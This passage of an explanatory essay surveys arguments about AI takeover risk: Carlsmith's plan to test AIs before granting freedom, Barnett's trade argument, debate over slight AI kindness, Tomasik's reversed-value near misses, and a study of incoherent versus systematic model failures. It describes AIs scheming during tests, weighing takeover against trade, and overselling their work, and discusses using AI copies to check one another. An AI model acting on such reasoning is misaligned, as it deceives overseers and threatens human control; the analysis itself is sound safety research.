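All of these problems could arise even if the AI's motives were like a human's. An AI with human scruples could still look for loopholes, as human lawyers do. Strange motives make the problems worse because the loopholes are harder to predict, but the AI won't necessarily find one that leads to catastrophe.

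Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike those in its training, because it would have more options. Carlsmith suggests that developers make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, and test it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. The added freedom would change its circumstances but not its mind. This plan fails if the AI is scheming during the tests, as Carlsmith acknowledges, or if it becomes more capable after its release.

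He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on a superintelligence whose motives nobody understands. He hopes that earlier AIs will follow instructions about as reliably as present ones do, and can help researchers find a better method. Most of his reply therefore concerns the first human-level systems, and it gives much less reason for confidence about what might follow them.

### Living with those who want different things

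Matthew Barnett of Mechanize offers another reason why AIs may not need to share our values. People already live safely among others who want different things, because they can trade and a legal system protects them. He imagines someone hiring an AI that cares only about paperclips. The AI does the job and spends its wages on paperclips, and both sides are better off.

Barnett thinks even very capable AIs might prefer this to violence. A takeover could fail, and the more allies it needed, the more likely someone would be to expose it. A highly skilled AI could earn high wages instead. People would start out owning a great deal of property and could live on the income, as retired people do now. AIs might respect that property partly to protect themselves, because each generation of AIs will eventually become obsolete. If they robbed people for being weak, newer AIs might do the same to them.

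The standard objection is that this peace depends on a balance of power. People don't trade with ants, and a superintelligence might need us no more than we need ants. Suppose an AI could use someone's land and energy to produce goods worth 100, while buying everything that person can offer would cost it 5. The AI would gain from trade if it had to respect the person's property, but it would gain far more by taking the property.

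Participants in a discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* disagreed over the same point. One argued that takeover would have serious downsides for an AI because no single AI would control everything. Another replied that this assumes takeover is hard without showing it. The first conceded that the argument didn't cover a peaceful takeover, in which people gradually and lawfully hand control to AIs. People could lose control this way without any AI breaking a rule.

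Barnett's argument is most persuasive while AIs are about as capable as people and compete with one another. If they become far more capable, our safety will depend on whether they make one another respect human property. They could have good reason to protect property rights among themselves and still agree to exclude us.

### Would a little concern be enough?

A superintelligence with mostly inhuman goals might still care about people slightly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks this is fairly plausible, since people are somewhat kind to animals. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would use to help weaker agents get what they want. In their exchange, he and Soares discuss a share of one trillionth.

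An AI that controlled a galaxy could easily keep people alive and comfortable with a trillionth of its resources, if it wanted to. If the galaxy had 100 billion stars like the Sun, a trillionth of their output would equal a tenth of the Sun's. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

Soares accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on existing people in exactly the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubts that the AI would care about those particular people and what they want. An AI that cared in a slightly different way might replace us with creatures that were easier to please, or keep us alive in conditions we would hate.

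In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares us with horses, which are no longer much use for transport but survive because some people enjoy having them around. For an AI to keep us for the same reason, it would have to enjoy having us around more than anything it could make from our atoms. He thinks that such an AI would spare us but that nobody yet knows how to build one.

Yudkowsky replies to Christiano's side that a superintelligence won't leave even a little sunlight for Earth. The AI would give up almost nothing by leaving it, but if it places no value on people, it has no reason to give up even that. Yudkowsky doubts that it will care about people at all.

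Learning from human writing may well make language models more likely to acquire some concern for us. But an AI could care about us and still do us great harm. One participant in the debate, who expected some kindness, put the chance that AI would kill people at 50%. People might die in a struggle for control, or the AI might have other preferences about us that conflict with our own, including spite. Even if an AI that took control let everyone live in comfort, this would still be severe misalignment, because humanity would have permanently lost control of its future.

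### Near misses

Partial concern would be worse than none if it led an AI to create suffering that an indifferent AI would have no reason to create. Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering calls this a near miss. In its simplest example, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it. The AI then tries to create whatever people consider worst, and the result is worse when the description is more accurate.

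In 2019, OpenAI researchers were using human ratings to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model, when a coding mistake reversed the reward. GPT-2 kept writing fluent English but learned to produce sexually explicit text, which raters had been told to rate very low. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. This was nearly a complete reversal of the intended goal, but the harm was negligible because GPT-2 could only write text and its developers could correct the mistake.

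Tomasik also gives an everyday example. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign was asked about a suspicious email to its chairman, John Podesta. The aide meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which was more dangerous than replying with gibberish would have been, and hackers got into Podesta's account.

A less extreme near miss would be an AI that tries to fill the universe with happy minds but misunderstands what makes a mind happy. It might create enormous numbers of depressed or anxious minds. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to create such minds for their own sake.

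Attempts to teach an AI to prevent suffering could therefore backfire. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the maximum suffering that is physically possible. Success could prevent at most that millionth, while a reversed goal could create the maximum. If the chance of a reversal were more than one in a million, the attempt would do more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that people should stop trying to make AI care about suffering.

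Such reversals will probably be rare. Error-correcting memory can fix random faults, and separate teams can check each other's work. A language model also doesn't store its values as a single formula that one wrong sign could reverse. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says current methods are too crude to make a close miss likely. He expects AIs to get some values roughly right in training but pursue something very different outside it.

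The villainous persona behind emergent misalignment in modern models is a little like a reversal of human values. But fictional villains usually want money or power, which is very different from wanting to create as much suffering as possible.

Near misses may not be worse on average than other failures. An indifferent AI might run simulations full of suffering minds because they were useful for its work, while an AI with nearly human values might avoid the worst kinds of agony. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm view.

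### Erratic failures and systematic ones

All these scenarios involve an AI that pursues the wrong thing consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether AI failures look like this or are more like random blunders. Each time a model attempted a question, its answer could be wrong in the same way as before or in a new way. They separated these two kinds of error with a standard formula,

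error = bias² + variance,

where bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. They call the share of the error that comes from variance its incoherence.

Suppose the right answer is zero. A model that always answers 3 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0%. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so its incoherence is 100%.

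The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the models usually attempted each one at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This could have been because harder questions take longer, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were again much more incoherent, though about as accurate as shorter ones.

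Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their incoherence stayed about the same or rose, and that trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that their aim improved faster than their reliability in reaching the target.

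Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the results are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some comfort, because a takeover would probably require many steps. If an AI had a 2% chance of losing track of its plan at each of 200 steps, it would complete fewer than 2% of such plans.

But incoherence is only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If the model's squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and its variance from 3 to 2, its incoherence rises from 25% to 67%, even though its answers vary less. A more capable AI could be more incoherent in this sense and still be better at carrying out long plans.

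The measure also doesn't detect goals. A model that has learned a false fact may give the same wrong answer every time without having a goal. On open-ended safety questions, the team measured only how much the answers varied, and an AI with a fixed aim could express it in many ways. The main tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. Greenblatt's reports of models overselling their work may be an example, since those errors nearly always make the work look better than it is. The commercial models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

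The distinction still matters for safety, because people can use copies of an AI to check one another. If each of three copies has a 10% chance of approving a harmful action and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it only 0.1% of the time. But if they share a flaw, they may all approve it together, and the risk stays at 10%. In the study, averaging several answers from o4-mini likewise reduced the variance but not the bias.

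Checking an AI's work is less effective after it has acted, because many actions are irreversible. Even an AI with no bad goal could cause a severe accident if people trusted it with dangerous tasks often enough. If each task carried a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a million independent tasks would be about 63%.
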